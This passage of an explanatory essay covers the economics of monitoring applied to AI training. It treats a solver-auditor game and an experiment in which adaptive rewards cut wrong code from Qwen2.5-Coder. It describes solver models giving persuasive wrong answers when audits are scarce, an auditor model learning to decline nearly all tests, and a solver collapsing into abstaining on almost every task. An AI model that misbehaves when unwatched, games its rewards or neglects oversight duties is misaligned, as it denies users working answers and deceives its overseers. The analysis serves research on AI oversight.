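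More checking and a lower evidence threshold both increase deterrence, but lowering the threshold hurts honest agents more for the same deterrence. Suppose the monitor checks half of all conduct at a threshold of 1.5, with a penalty of 10. Checking 60% of conduct instead would raise the violator's expected loss by 20% and the honest agent's from 0.33 to 0.40. Lowering the threshold to about 1.05 would have the same effect on violators but raise the honest agent's expected loss to 0.74. This is because the lower threshold adds only the cases with the weakest evidence, while extra checks add cases with evidence of average strength. Extra checks cost more, so the best combination balances that cost against the honest activity that penalties discourage.

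### When the checker has incentives of its own

So far the designer has been able to set the rate of checking and keep to it. If the checker is a trained model, its rewards determine how often it checks. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this case as a game between a solver, which produces an answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to send the answer for an expensive review.

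The solver gains a fixed amount, the temptation, from misbehaving, for instance by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. If an audit exposes this, the solver's reward falls by the penalty gap. In one example, the temptation is 1, the penalty gap is 4, and the auditor gains 1 point for each catch, loses 0.2 for each audit and loses 0.5 for each false alarm. No fixed pair of choices is stable with these values. If the solver always behaves, the auditor only loses points by auditing, so it stops. The solver then does better by misbehaving, which makes auditing worthwhile again.

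The game has an equilibrium only when both sides mix their choices, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

aligned share = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

audit rate = temptation / penalty gap

| | Aligned share | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 53% | 25% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 8 | 53% | 12.5% |
| Catch reward doubled to 2 | 72% | 25% |
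| Audit cost halved to 0.1 | 60% | 25% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves auditing and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged. A heavier penalty would deter more if auditing stayed at 25%, but the auditor cuts back until the solver is again indifferent. Only the auditor's rewards and costs affect how often the solver behaves well. *Penalty has no impact on crime*, a 1990 paper by George Tsebelis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, reaches a similar conclusion.

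This result depends on the auditor being free to audit less. If the designer could keep the audit rate just above 25%, honesty would always be the better choice, and doubling the penalty gap would halve the auditing needed, as Becker's argument predicts.

If reviews make random errors, the equilibrium audit rate becomes temptation / (J × penalty gap). At the original penalty gap, the rate doubles to 50% when J = 0.5, and even constant auditing can't deter the solver when J is below 0.25. In this version of the model, the auditor earns the catch reward for any adverse verdict, including a mistaken one. With w = 0.1, a catch reward above 6.5 therefore makes auditing profitable even if every answer is honest. The solver then always answers honestly, but the auditor sends every answer for review and one in ten is wrongly penalised.

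Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, find a related problem with inspectors who learn from their own data. In their model, the risk of violations switches unseen between high and low, and inspectors learn about it only from the violations they catch. An inspector who considers only the immediate benefit of each check stops checking when the risk looks low, and so can't notice when it rises. In the long run this does no better than ignoring the data. An inspector who also values the information from checks keeps checking at a reduced rate, and agents violate less because they expect these checks. The advantage vanishes if agents see the same data and can predict when checks will be scarce.

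Agarwal and colleagues propose another way to keep the auditor flagging errors. A trusted judge would review every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. If the judge found an error the auditor had missed, both the solver and the auditor could lose points. They have not tested this in training.

### Changing the rewards during training

Designers ideally want a solver that behaves well without being audited, but no fixed set of rewards makes that state stable as long as the solver has any incentive to misbehave. Training doesn't generally bring the models to the mixed equilibrium either. Because models change gradually, Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the rewards during training to keep both models near the desired state.

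They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. Training ran for 80 rounds, each using one of eight reward tables. After each round, a controller scored the outcomes on separate tasks, giving 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught error. It then chose the next table by Thompson sampling, which favours options that have done well but keeps trying uncertain ones.

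The researchers call a wrong program a hallucination and count it as a share of all responses, including abstentions.

| Training | Hallucinations on 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Adaptive rewards produced 52% fewer hallucinations than the best of the other methods. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, the hallucination rate with adaptive rewards was 56.8%, 32% lower than the 84.0% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

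Much of the improvement came from abstaining, and the solver tended to abstain on tasks it would have failed. When the researchers made it answer the held-out tasks it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 99% and 85%. But the solver abstained so often on LiveCodeBench that it solved fewer tasks than the model trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and it did worse than the untrained model by the researchers' own scoring.

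A solver trained without an auditor, with a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program, ended up abstaining on 97.5% of the held-out tasks and all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. To maximise its expected reward, it should have attempted any task it had more than a 10% chance of solving. GRPO's normalisation may explain why it abstained so much more than that. If seven attempts at a task fail and one response abstains, the abstention gets the same advantage as a correct program would in its place, even though its reward is only a tenth as large.

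Avoiding this collapse can't be credited to the auditor alone, because the rewards differed too. Under the default table, an uncaught wrong program earned the same 0.1 as an abstention, so abstaining was better than submitting a wrong program only when the auditor was catching errors.

With the default rewards fixed throughout, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of programs partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left fewer bugs to catch, as in the game. That can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of responses on held-out tasks were still wrong programs. The default rewards also made declining safe, because it carried no penalty, while an unusable test lost the auditor 2 points, a false alarm 1 and a test that missed a bug 0.15. An auditor that was poor at writing tests would have learned to decline even when there were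 plenty of bugs to find.

Each method had only one training run, so the differences could partly reflect chance, though the gap between 28.6% and roughly 60% is large. Programming tasks also have tests with unusually clear results. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the controller chose well, because the controller used each of the eight tables in 8 to 11 of the 80 rounds and its final estimates of their value were almost equal. Two of the tables also gave a higher reward for abstaining than any of the fixed schemes did, which could account for some of the fall in hallucinations. Choosing among the same tables at random would show whether the controller's choices mattered.
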